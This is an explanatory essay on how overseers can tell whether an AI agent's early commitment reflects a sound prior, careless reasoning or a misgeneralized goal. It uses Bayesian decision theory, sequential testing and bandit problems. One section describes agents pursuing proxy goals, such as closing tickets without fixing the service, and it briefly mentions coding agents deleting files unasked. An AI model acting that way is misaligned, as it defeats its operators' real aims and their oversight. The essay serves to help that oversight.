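# When a Capable Model Commits Early: Telling Justified Confidence from a Wrong Goal

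## Early commitment and its four possible explanations

An agent, human or artificial, commits early when it chooses a course of action after few observations and stops looking for more. This isn't necessarily a mistake. The agent may already know enough about the problem for one or two observations to settle it, or it may know little and be gambling. An overseer who lacks the agent's knowledge sees a decision based on little evidence in both cases. Early commitment is premature when the benefit of further evidence would have outweighed the time and resources needed to gather it. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents built on language models, reserving "premature commitment" for early settling that "forecloses useful revision".

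Suppose a software service has failed, and the cause is either A or B, each of which needs a different repair. An AI agent handles the incident and an engineer oversees it. A diagnostic check costs 2 and points to the true cause 80% of the time; a wrong repair costs 100. Before any check, the agent gives A a probability of 0.9 because it knows of many similar failures, most of them caused by A. The overseer doesn't know about those failures and gives A a probability of 0.5. The agent runs one check, which points to A, and starts repair A. This looks reckless to the overseer, because the agent has risked a loss of 100 on a single check that is wrong 20% of the time.

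### What one check does to a belief

An agent's prior is the probability it gives to A before the check, and its posterior is the probability it gives to A afterwards. The posterior is easiest to calculate using odds. A prior of 0.9 for A leaves 0.1 for B, so the prior odds are 9:1. The check points to A with probability 0.8 if A is the cause and 0.2 if B is the cause. A result pointing to A is therefore four times as probable under A as under B, which makes the likelihood ratio 4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds.

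| | Before the check | After a check pointing to A | After a check pointing to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 9:1 (90%) | 36:1 (97.3%) | 9:4 (69.2%) |
| Overseer | 1:1 (50%) | 4:1 (80%) | 1:4 (20%) |

The agent and the overseer have both reasoned correctly. They saw the same check and gave it the same weight, but their odds still differ by a factor of nine, as they did before it. This is easier to see with the logarithm of the odds, where each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount whatever the prior. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses that form for a game in which a model judges which of two urns a chip came from. If a share p of the chips match their urn's colour, one chip adds log(p/(1−p)). For p = 0.8 that is log 4, the same as one diagnostic check. The agent's prior of 9:1 is therefore worth about 1.6 checks. If the checks err independently,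 the overseer would need two agreeing checks to reach 16:1 and three to reach 64:1, so the agent's odds after one check fall between the overseer's after two and after three.

The last column of the table shows how an agent can seem stubborn. After a check that points to B, the overseer favours B at 80%, but the agent still favours A. The agent would favour B only after a second contrary check, which would bring its odds on A to 9:16. Anyone watching would probably conclude that the agent had ignored the first check, although the agent and the overseer both cut their odds on A by a factor of four.

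The overseer's 80% depends on a 50:50 prior as well as the evidence, so it is not automatically the cautious figure. That prior is a fairly specific claim about how often A occurs. *DIAG* (2026) gives an example of a reasoner ignoring the prior. Two machines make 60% and 40% of a factory's items, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. A student model was asked for the probability that a defective item came from the first machine. It compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8. The correct answer is 5/7. The error is small here, but if the first machine made only 1% of the items, the same method would still give 62.5% instead of the correct 1.66%.

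Whether 97.3% is high enough to stop checking is a separate calculation that depends on what another check could still change. The more immediate problem for the overseer is that all of this reasoning assumes the agent's 0.9 is accurate.

### Four explanations for the same repair

At least four different states of affairs would produce one check followed by repair A.

- The prior is informative and accurate. Of the failures that look like this one at the outset, A really does cause nine in ten.
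- The prior is sincere but bad. The agent does hold 0.9 and updates it properly, but its cases come from, say, an older version of the service, and A now causes only half of such failures.
- The agent handled the evidence carelessly. It misread the check, or gave it the wrong weight, or stopped after one check out of habit.
- The agent has a misgeneralized goal. In training, repair A always closed the ticket (the record of the incident), and the agent now aims at closing tickets, whether or not the service works.

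These can also occur together. An agent with a bad prior may be careless as well.

Waiting to see whether the repair works does not help much in telling an accurate prior from a bad one. If the prior is accurate, a repair started at odds of 36:1 fails one time in 37. If A in fact causes half of these failures, the repair fails one time in five. A single success is therefore only about 1.2 times as probable under the accurate prior as under the bad one, which makes it very weak evidence. A single failure is stronger evidence, favouring the bad prior by a factor of about 7, but an agent with an accurate prior will also fail occasionally.

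Knowing that an agent has committed to an answer also doesn't help tell whether the answer is correct. Mehta and Datta had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, answer 100 questions from a benchmark that requires searching for documents. It answered each question ten times, and they compared its internal activations across the ten runs at the fourth step. When the activations were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35), so the measure does partly reflect commitment, though much of the correlation came from runs that had retrieved the same text. Similarity did not distinguish correct answers from consistent wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions the model mostly got right and 0.932 on 21 that it got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer, a difference well within chance. When Mehta and Datta instructed the model to commit to a strategy, its runs became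 more uniform than with a neutral instruction of equal length, but its answers were no more accurate.

### Careless handling of evidence

Of the four explanations, carelessness has the most direct evidence from work like the agent's. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) ran six open models through 48,000 simulated failures of two cloud systems. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the reasoning records for sixteen kinds of failure. Two of these were anchoring, where the model fixed on one hypothesis too soon and neglected the alternatives, and failure to update, where it kept a claim that later evidence contradicted. Correct diagnoses were at least 15 percentage points less common when either was present.

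That is an association, and hard incidents may well cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. The models were also weak by present standards. The best one had the full diagnosis among its top three guesses 36% of the time on the easier system. The label is also hard to apply to the running example. Riddell and colleagues gave their models alerts and a map of the system but no history of similar failures, so the models had little basis for a quick conclusion. A judge using the same label might well call an agent with a sound 9:1 prior anchored, and would be making the overseer's mistake.

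A careless investigation can also reach a correct answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of diagnosis, includes investigations in which the agent named the right component and cause without directly verifying the fault. It also describes how an agent can create misleading evidence by probing a service on the wrong port, getting a real connection failure, and mistaking it for a symptom of the incident.

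Search agents often stop too soon, at least in some tests. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an evaluation called SeekBench in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, and another study in which models relied on superficial stopping rules such as the number of turns. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), agents' final answers also depended on which document came first, and the effect was larger when the agents searched for and opened documents themselves than when they received them all at the start. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this effect, because it multiplies probabilities, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. If two orderings of the same independent checks lead to different repairs, something other than the prior is affecting the result.

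A model can also update carelessly by giving its earlier answer too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much weight nine models give their own earlier answer once outside evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the prior odds a weight of 1, but on arithmetic questions the models' weights lay between 0.20 and 0.65. If the repair agent had a weight of 0.5, its prior odds would shrink from 9:1 to 3:1. The check would then multiply them by 4, giving 12:1, or 92.3%, instead of 36:1, or 97.3%. Models also respond differently to the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that sixteen pieces of scientific evidence moved some models roughly three times as far as others. So an evaluator cannot assume that an agent that reports 97.3% got there by multiplying 9 by 4.

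### Goal misgeneralization

An agent with a misgeneralized goal, by contrast, may have sound beliefs. If its goal is to close tickets, it could privately give A a probability of 0.5 and still start repair A, because that probability is irrelevant to its goal.

The standard demonstration involves a small game-playing network, not a language model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still ran the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

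"Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. To test whether it had instead learned to seek the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but appears to optimize something other than its training reward, and so scores badly on that reward. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit has a capability failure instead.

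Scores alone can hide the difference. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. That score is weak evidence of partial success, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident.

Training on more varied levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves why rare exceptions may fail to help. Training only finds a policy within some margin of the best. If situations where the intended goal and its stand-in call for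 different actions make up a smaller share of training than that margin, a policy that always pursues the stand-in can still be near-optimal. For example, if one training incident in a thousand had a closed ticket but a broken service, an agent that only closed tickets would lose at most a thousandth of the attainable reward. The paper's remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the training situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the paper's experiments, this made misgeneralization less frequent but did not always eliminate it.

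The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists goal misgeneralization as one way a model can become misaligned, by drawing the wrong general lesson from its training data. It uses the coin as its example, though it describes the agent as heading for the coin's old location, which is slightly too simple, as the passable wall shows. The report distinguishes misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the model a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want. If the repair agent's developers rewarded closed tickets, they specified the wrong goal. If they rewarded a working service, and tickets happened to close whenever the service recovered, the reward was right but the agent still learned the wrong thing from it. The report treats alignment in general as an open scientific problem and counts more diverse training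 environments among the promising directions.

### Why the explanation matters

Each explanation calls for a different response, and the wrong response can do harm. If the prior is accurate, the agent needs no correction. The overseer needs to see the record of past failures, and a rule demanding more checks would add work to every incident. If the prior is bad, the agent needs better records, and will then correct the prior itself. Better records do little for a careless agent, which needs a different way of reading and weighing them. If the agent aims at closing tickets, better records and sharper reasoning are, if anything, dangerous, because they help it close more tickets. It needs training on incidents where a closed ticket doesn't mean a working service, and limits on what it may do alone until it has been trained.

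The last two explanations are hard to distinguish in practice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, runs into this problem with coding agents that delete files without being asked. Such an agent may have a conflicting aim, or it may have misunderstood the request. The study's classifier defaults to ordinary error in unclear cases. That seems fair for an error-prone model, but less so for one that otherwise diagnoses faults well.

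An evaluator does best to ask first whether stopping after one check was right, taking the agent's 0.9 as given, because that question is the easiest to answer. If stopping was wrong, the fault probably lies in how the agent handled the evidence or in its goal, and the evaluator can leave the prior for later. If stopping was right, the next step is to find out where the 0.9 came from and how often the agent has been right when it was this sure. Tests of the goal come after that. They change the facts of the case and check whether the agent's conduct changes with them. To interpret the result, the evaluator must already know what an honest belief would have led the agent to do.

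## Working out when more evidence is worth its cost

Even if the agent's 0.9 confidence is accurate, it may have been wrong to stop after one check. Another check would have cost 2, while a wrong repair costs 100. The extra check was worth making if it was likely enough to lead the agent to a better repair.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

The value of evidence is the expected loss from choosing now minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing it. Its upper limit is the value of perfect information, which is what the decision-maker would gain by learning the true cause for certain. Write P(h) for the probability of cause h, and L(a, h) for the loss from repair a when h is the cause. Then:

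value of perfect information = min_a Σ_h P(h) L(a, h) − Σ_h P(h) min_a L(a, h)

The term before the minus sign is the expected loss from the best repair chosen now. The term after it is the expected loss when the decision-maker picks the best repair for each cause, which is zero here because a correct repair incurs no loss. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 to the agent, who would otherwise choose A with a 10% risk of losing 100, and 50 to the overseer. These are the most that each should give up for any evidence.

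A real check leaves some doubt. If its possible results are e, the decision-maker sees one of them, updates, and then chooses:

value of one observation = min_a Σ_h P(h) L(a, h) − Σ_e P(e) min_a Σ_h P(h|e) L(a, h)

Starting from 50:50, the overseer would follow the check's result and be wrong 20% of the time. The expected loss would fall from 50 to 20, so one check is worth 30 to the overseer and costs only 2.

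One check would change the agent's confidence but not its choice of repair, so it has no value for making that choice. If the result points to A (probability 0.74), the agent chooses A with a 2.7% risk of error. If it points to B (probability 0.26), the agent still chooses A, with a 30.8% risk. The average loss is 0.74 × 2.7 + 0.26 × 30.8 = 10, the same as without the check.

If the agent could run only one check, it should have started repair A without checking, because a single result pointing to B would not change the repair. But it can check again after that result, and a second result pointing to B would change the repair. So the first check is worth running only if the agent can follow it with others.

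### Wald's test and the stopping boundary

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting observations in such a series. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, the question came from the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where it had reached the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents his answer, now known as the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios so far. If the product rises above an upper limit, the tester accepts one hypothesis; if it falls below a lower limit, the tester accepts the other. Otherwise, the tester takes another observation.

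Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. A fixed rule such as "always run three checks" is therefore wasteful. It requires a third check even when the first two agree, and stops at three even when the results are mixed.

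Wald's test doesn't need a prior, but the limits have to come from somewhere. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the choice between acting and sampling again when both mistakes and samples have a cost. In the repair example, let p be the current probability of A and J(p) the lowest expected cost from this point on. Then:

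J(p) = min{ 100(1 − p), 100p, 2 + E[J(p′)] }

The three options are repair A, repair B, and another check. After another check, the belief becomes p′ and the same choice arises again. Equations of this form are called Bellman equations.

As p approaches 1, the expected cost of repair A falls towards zero, but another check always costs at least 2. So at some probability below 1, repairing starts to cost less than checking. That probability is the stopping boundary, and B has a matching one. QuantEcon also proves that once the belief has crossed the boundary, greater certainty never makes another check worthwhile.

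The boundary applies to the posterior, so an agent whose prior is closer to it needs less evidence to reach it. Agents with the same costs and the same checks have the same boundary, whatever their priors.

### Solving the repair example

The equation defines J in terms of itself, so the practical way to solve it is to limit the number of checks and work backwards. With no checks left, the agent must act, at an expected cost of 10. With one left, it should still act, because the check would add 2 to the cost and could not change the repair. With two, the expected cost falls to 9.7, because two results pointing to B would change the repair. It falls to 8.3 with three and 7.9 with four, and settles at about 6.6 with no limit.

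The table gives the cost of repairing immediately, assuming the more probable cause, and the cost of running at least one more check and then choosing the best way to continue.

| Situation | Probability of A | Repair now | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before any check | 90% | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Agent, after one result for A | 97.3% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Agent, after one result for B | 69.2% | 30.8 | 10.1 |
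| Overseer, before any check | 50% | 50.0 | 11.2 |
| Overseer, after one result for A | 80% | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| Overseer, after two results for A | 94.1% | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Overseer, after three results for A | 98.5% | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Before any check, the agent's best plan is to start with one, for a total expected cost of 6.6. The check costs 2, and what follows costs 2.7 with probability 0.74 or 10.1 with probability 0.26. After a result for A, repairing has an expected cost of 2.7, compared with 4.0 for checking again. Another check isn't worthwhile because only three results for B in a row would now change the repair, and the chance of that is about 2%. The agent was therefore right to run one check and then stop.

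The overseer should repair A only after seeing three more results for A than for B. A lead of two is nearly enough, but at 94.1% confidence in A, repairing has an expected loss of 5.9, compared with 5.3 for checking again. The threshold for repairing therefore lies between the overseer's 94.1% and the agent's 97.3%, and solving the equation for other starting beliefs puts it at about 94.9%, or odds of nearly 19:1. The agent starts at 9:1, so one check is enough to raise its odds by the required factor of slightly more than two, while the overseer starts at 1:1 and needs its odds to rise by a factor of nearly 19.

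The model and the overseer are following the same rule from different priors. The overseer's objection is sound if the prior is 50:50, because stopping after one check then costs 20, while continuing costs 9.2.

The overseer can also look for signs of this reasoning in the agent's record. An agent that reasons this way would have checked again if the first result had pointed to B, whereas one that would have repaired A regardless wasted the 2 it spent on the check. The record of an agent that follows the solution should therefore contain both short and long investigations. If its prior is accurate, about 74% of incidents end after a single check, and the average is 1.9 checks, compared with 4.8 under the overseer's plan.

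*Sequential hypothesis testing*, a set of lecture notes from 2023, gives a simpler way to spot excessive checking. The best plan can't have a higher expected cost than acting immediately, so its expected number of checks can't exceed the expected loss from acting immediately divided by the cost of a check. That limit is 10/2 = 5 for the agent and 50/2 = 25 for the overseer. Both limits are loose, but they can be calculated without solving a Bellman equation.

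All of this assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If the check reads a faulty sensor, running it again may repeat the first error. If every repeat is bound to give the same result, the agent effectively has only one check and should go straight to repair A.

### How cost, stakes and the quality of evidence move the boundary

In the next table, one feature of the problem changes at a time. The last two columns show how many more results for A than for B each party needs before starting repair A.

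| Change | Boundary | Agent | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 1 | 3 |
| A check costs 4 | 89.2% | 0 | 2 |
| A check is right 95% of the time | 97.5% | 1 | 2 |
| A check is right 60% of the time | 67.9% | 0 | 2 |
| A wrong repair costs 10,000 | 99.96% | 4 | 6 |

Doubling the cost of a check lowers the boundary below the agent's prior, so the agent should repair A without checking. This would look worse to an overseer than stopping after one check, but it is the best decision because repairing has an expected cost of 10, slightly less than the 10.4 for checking first. QuantEcon illustrates the same effect in a problem where a wrong decision costs 25 and an observation costs 1.25. In 500 simulated runs, the optimal rule used an average of 2.8 observations and was right 80% of the time, so an agent that stops at the right time can still be wrong in 20% of cases. When the cost of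 an observation doubled, the rule used fewer observations and was right less often.

More accurate checks raise the level of confidence at which the overseer should stop checking. When a check is right 95% of the time, an overseer who is 95% sure should run another, because it removes most of the remaining risk at a cost of only 2. The overseer still needs fewer checks in total, since each one moves the odds by a factor of 19. A check that is right only 60% of the time moves the odds by a factor of 1.5, and an overseer who is already 68% sure should not run it.

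The stakes make the biggest difference. Suppose a wrong repair destroys customer data and costs 10,000. After one result for A, repairing immediately has an expected cost of 270, while checking further costs about 15. The behaviour that was optimal before is now premature commitment, even though the prior is just as accurate. Before repairing, the agent needs four more results for A than for B, which takes about seven checks on average and brings the odds for A to 2,304:1.

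Before questioning the agent's prior, the overseer should ask how much loss the agent expected from a wrong repair. An agent that assigns A a probability of 0.9 but estimates that loss at 100, when it is really 10,000, will stop checking far too soon. A deadline can also explain an early stop. *Sequential hypothesis testing* proves that the range of probabilities in which another check is worthwhile can only shrink as fewer opportunities to check remain.

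The two-hypothesis problem doesn't cover cases where the decision-maker also chooses what to sample. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, extends it to an experimenter who divides units between two treatments while deciding when to stop. The repair agent would face a harder problem of this kind if it could learn the cause by trying a repair.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

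In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent maximizing expected utility never does worse in expectation by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 version to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

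The proof compares choosing an act before seeing a result with choosing one afterward. For each act j and possible result k, let g(k, j) be the sum, over the hypotheses, of the act's utility times the joint probability of the hypothesis and the result. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so its expected utility is max_j Σ_k g(k, j). An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so its expected utility is Σ_k max_j g(k, j). The second value is at least as large as the first, because the agent that looks can still pick the same act for every result. The two are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result. The repair agent is in this position when only one check is available, so looking at a free check doesn't change its expected utility.

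Good also applied the theorem to evidence an agent already holds. Consulting a record is a kind of observation, so an agent should consult its records whenever doing so takes almost no time or effort. An overseer who can read the agent's past failures just as easily should do so before deciding whether to intervene.

The theorem has several exceptions, some of them practical. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the proof assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the situation. His example is a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Similarly, a diagnostic that restarts the service could destroy evidence or make the failure worse.

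The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that no one should be certain of this, and shows that the doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence. In one of Neth's examples, two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet pays 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so the best choice is not to bet. A free weather report would make one horse 75% likely to win, and betting on that horse would gain 0.25 on average. But a bettor who misread the report and backed the other horse would lose 1.25 on average. The report is therefore worth hearing only if the chance of this mistake is below one in six.

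Neth's argument only requires the agent to give some probability to making mistakes, even if it never makes any. This might be a reasonable worry for a language model that has often misread diagnostic output, but it would be a poor excuse if the agent otherwise reads such output well.

Good's theorem concerns one's own decisions, and Neth notes that it doesn't extend to deciding whether someone else should see more evidence. Suppose an overseer is 99% sure that A needs repair and the agent is only 60% sure. Without another check, the agent will repair A, and the overseer expects a 1% chance of error. If the agent runs one more free check, it will follow the result, which the overseer expects to be wrong 20% of the time. An overseer with better information than the agent would do better to share it than to order another check.

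The remaining exceptions depend on which theory of rational choice one accepts. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities for A instead of a single number, under the plausible existing decision rules. Skyrms shows that it also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world and not only by what it causes. Ordinary diagnostic checks rarely raise these cases. If a capable agent refuses a free and harmless check that could change its choice, the refusal needs an explanation, so offering such a check is a useful test.

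### When very few samples are enough

So far we have considered only what it takes to gather evidence by looking at the world. Thinking also takes time, and Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how much of it is worthwhile. Their decision-maker has beliefs that are too complicated for exact calculation, so it imagines samples, which are possible states of the world drawn according to their probability given the evidence. It then chooses the option that does best in most of them. More samples improve the choice but leave less time for other decisions.

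With two options, most of the benefit comes from the first sample. If the better option's probability of being correct is equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, a guess is right half the time and a decision based on one sample is right 67% of the time. Unlimited samples would raise this only to 75%, because the decision-maker's beliefs are uncertain.

Vul and colleagues then looked for the number of samples that earns the most per unit of time. That number depends on how long an action takes compared with a sample. When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one earns, one sample is best if the action takes less than ten times as long as a sample. When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing without any sample is best if the action takes less than twice as long. In their extreme case, a person has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct answer earns $1.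 Guessing 100 times earns $50 on average. Spending a second on a sample before each action leaves time for only 50 actions, which earn $50 only if every one is correct.

Stopping once the evidence is strong enough, as in Wald's rule, gave nearly the same result as taking a fixed number of samples. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the average number of samples stayed at zero or one whenever the action took less than 25 times as long as a sample. Harder problems justified more samples, but even with 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of action and sampling times.

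These results apply to a long run of small decisions in which each mistake does little harm. They don't apply to the repair agent, whose mistake costs fifty times as much as a check. Vul and colleagues expected people to take more samples when more was at stake, and found some support for this in 25 earlier experiments on repeated choices. The stakes correlated with the estimated number of samples at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The experiments differed in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

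The agent could also gain only so much by thinking longer. It can sample from its own beliefs to work out what they imply, but this gives it no new information about the service. If it has calculated 97.3% correctly, it can learn more only from another check or another record. An overseer who sees a short chain of reasoning and a short investigation therefore shouldn't assume that one explains the other.

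### Could an ideal reasoner need almost no data?

Yudkowsky (2008) makes a much stronger claim about early conclusions in the short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars brighten and dim to send humanity a message at one bit per second. Humanity, which is unusually intelligent in the story and has ten years between instalments, works out a physics for the senders' universe from a few grids of data. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was nowhere near using the evidence efficiently. He argues that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame.

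Yudkowsky claims that the reasoner would consider general relativity, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's. Three frames could hardly make it dominant, because near the ground the two theories' predictions for the apple differ by about one part in a billion, or less than a nanometre over a one-metre fall. A webcam can't detect that, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1 and the prior odds between the theories barely change. If the reasoner takes general relativity seriously after three frames, the reason must lie almost entirely in its prior.

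Yudkowsky's argument appeals to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, so his ideal reasoner already has general relativity among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame. Running the method in full would take infinite computing power, so a real agent has to get its hypotheses and their weights elsewhere, such as from training or past cases.

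Yudkowsky also states that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. At that rate, picking out one hypothesis from a million equally probable ones takes about twenty bits. A video frame contains far more than that, so the amount of data is rarely the obstacle. He adds that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation, so more data helps to choose between hypotheses only if they predict different data. In the story, scientists spend years with two leading theories of the first grid, and then the first 128 bits of the second grid rule out one of them, because the theories had made different predictions about it.

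A single observation can therefore justify commitment without a strong prior if it is specific enough. If the repair agent had found an error message a thousand times as probable under A as under B, the overseer's odds on A would have risen from 1:1 to 1,000:1, and the overseer would have agreed to the repair at once. The diagnostic check in the example multiplies the odds by only 4, and the boundary is at nearly 19:1, so any agent that is right to stop after that one check must have had odds of almost 5:1 on A before the check.

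## When acting is also the way to learn

In the repair example, the agent could investigate before acting, but often that isn't possible. If a supplier has just released a new repair script, no diagnostic check will show how often the script works, and the agent can find out only by using it on real failures. Each use may fix the service, and it also gives the agent evidence about how reliable the script is. An agent that always uses the familiar repair gets predictable results but learns nothing about the new script.

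Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and can learn about a machine's payoffs only by playing it. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to William Thompson, who first stated it in 1933 with medical trials in mind.

### Two agents with the same estimate

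Suppose the agent expects two more failures of a particular kind. It knows from long experience that the familiar repair fixes 55% of them. Its best estimate for the new repair, whose true success rate is unknown, is 50%. A success counts as 1 and a failed repair as 0, with no further loss. Using the familiar repair both times yields 1.10 successes on average. Whether the agent should try the new repair despite its lower expected success rate depends on how sure it is of the 50% estimate.

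A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to express this. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Jacko describes the starting values of a and b as imagined successes and failures from before the first trial. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so the agent finds every success rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Beta(10, 10) has the same mean but puts more than 90% of the probability between 30% and 70%, much as if the agent had seen the repair work ten times and fail ten times.

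| Belief about the new repair | Estimate after one success | Expected successes, new repair first | Expected successes, familiar repair twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 66.7% | 1.108 | 1.10 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 52.4% | 1.05 | 1.10 |

With the flat prior, trying the new repair lowers the expected success rate in the first incident from 55% to 50%, a loss of 5 percentage points. Half the time the new repair succeeds, and the agent then expects it to work 66.7% of the time in the second incident, 11.7 points more than the familiar repair. The other half of the time it fails, and the agent goes back to the familiar repair. The expected gain in the second incident is half of 11.7 points, or about 5.8, which is slightly more than the loss in the first, so the agent tries the new repair.

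With Beta(10, 10), a success would raise the estimate only to 52.4%, and the agent would still use the familiar repair in the second incident. Trying the new repair would lose 0.05 without changing that choice, so the agent never tries it. This looks stubborn to an overseer who has heard the agent give the new repair an even chance of working. The overseer would need to know how much experience the 50% estimate is based on, which the estimate alone doesn't show.

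The advantage of trying the new repair first also depends on how many incidents are still to come. With three incidents ahead instead of two, the flat-prior agent's advantage grows from 0.008 to 0.075, because the agent could apply a good result to two later incidents instead of one.

### Planning with beliefs as part of the state

The calculation above treats the agent's belief as something its actions will change. A Bayes-adaptive decision process does this in general. Its state has two parts: the condition of the world, s, and the agent's belief about whatever it doesn't know, b. The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation over such pairs:

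V(s, b) = max_a { r(s, b, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) }

Here r is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a, and P is the probability of each next condition s′, averaged over everything the agent considers possible. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after the agent sees s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. A plan that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning it earns the highest expected return relative to the stated prior.

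The equation contains no bonus for curiosity. Learning has value only because V may be higher at the new belief than at the old one. For the two repairs, the world's condition stays the same and the belief reduces to two counts. With n incidents left, no discounting and m = a/(a + b), the equation becomes:

V_n(a, b) = max{ 0.55 + V_{n−1}(a, b), m + m V_{n−1}(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) V_{n−1}(a, b + 1) }

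The first option, the familiar repair, leaves the belief unchanged. The second, the new repair, moves it one step in either direction. In a fuller problem, the agent's actions also change the world. A failed repair might leave the database locked and rule out some repairs, and the agent would then have to plan which situations to put itself in to learn what it needs.

Jacko argues that such equations can be solved exactly for two options with success-or-failure results, although people often assume that the number of possible beliefs grows too fast. On a computer with about 32 gigabytes of memory, Jacko's software found the optimal first decision for a trial of 4,440 patients, and it could store a complete plan for 1,440. Adding more options or letting the world change soon makes exact solutions infeasible, but neural networks trained on many related problems can come close to the optimal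 behaviour without solving the equation.

### The Gittins index

John Gittins and David Jones showed in 1974 that for one class of bandit problems, an agent can assess each option separately, without comparing whole plans. These problems have endless rounds, and a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one round earlier. A γ of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that each round is the last, which gives an expected total of ten rounds.

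The Gittins index of an option is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that the agent can get from it:

G = max_τ E[ Σ_{t<τ} γ^t r_t ] / E[ Σ_{t<τ} γ^t ]

The maximum is taken over stopping rules τ, which are rules for when to abandon the option, after at least one use, based on its rewards so far. The index is higher than the expected reward because the agent can keep a good option and abandon a bad one. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as the value of a fixed alternative that the agent would be equally happy to take instead of trying the uncertain option. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (2013) applies the index to clinical trials, with a separate beta distribution for the belief about each treatment.

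With a flat prior on the new repair and γ = 0.9, using it once and stopping gives a ratio of 0.5, which is just the expected payoff. If the agent keeps using it until it first fails, the expected discounted reward is 1.73 and the expected discounted time is 2.56, so the ratio is 0.677. Rules that let the agent continue after a failure if it follows a run of successes give slightly higher ratios, and the highest of these, about 0.70, is the index.

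The agent should therefore prefer this repair to one known to work 65% of the time, even though the choice looks reckless when the agent gives the new repair only a 50% chance of working. Always using the 65% repair yields 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 discounted successes. Using the new repair until it fails, and the 65% repair from then on, yields 1.73 + 0.65 × (10 − 2.56) = 6.57, and the best plan yields a little more. The agent expects the first attempt to fail half the time. When it does, the index falls to about 0.50 and the agent returns to the 65% repair for good, so an overseer would see one failure that looks pointless, followed by a retreat.

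With the same discount factor, the agent that started from Beta(10, 10) would still choose a familiar repair that works 55% of the time over the new one. So an agent that looks reckless and one that looks stubborn can have the same estimate, goal and discount factor, and differ only in how much they already know.

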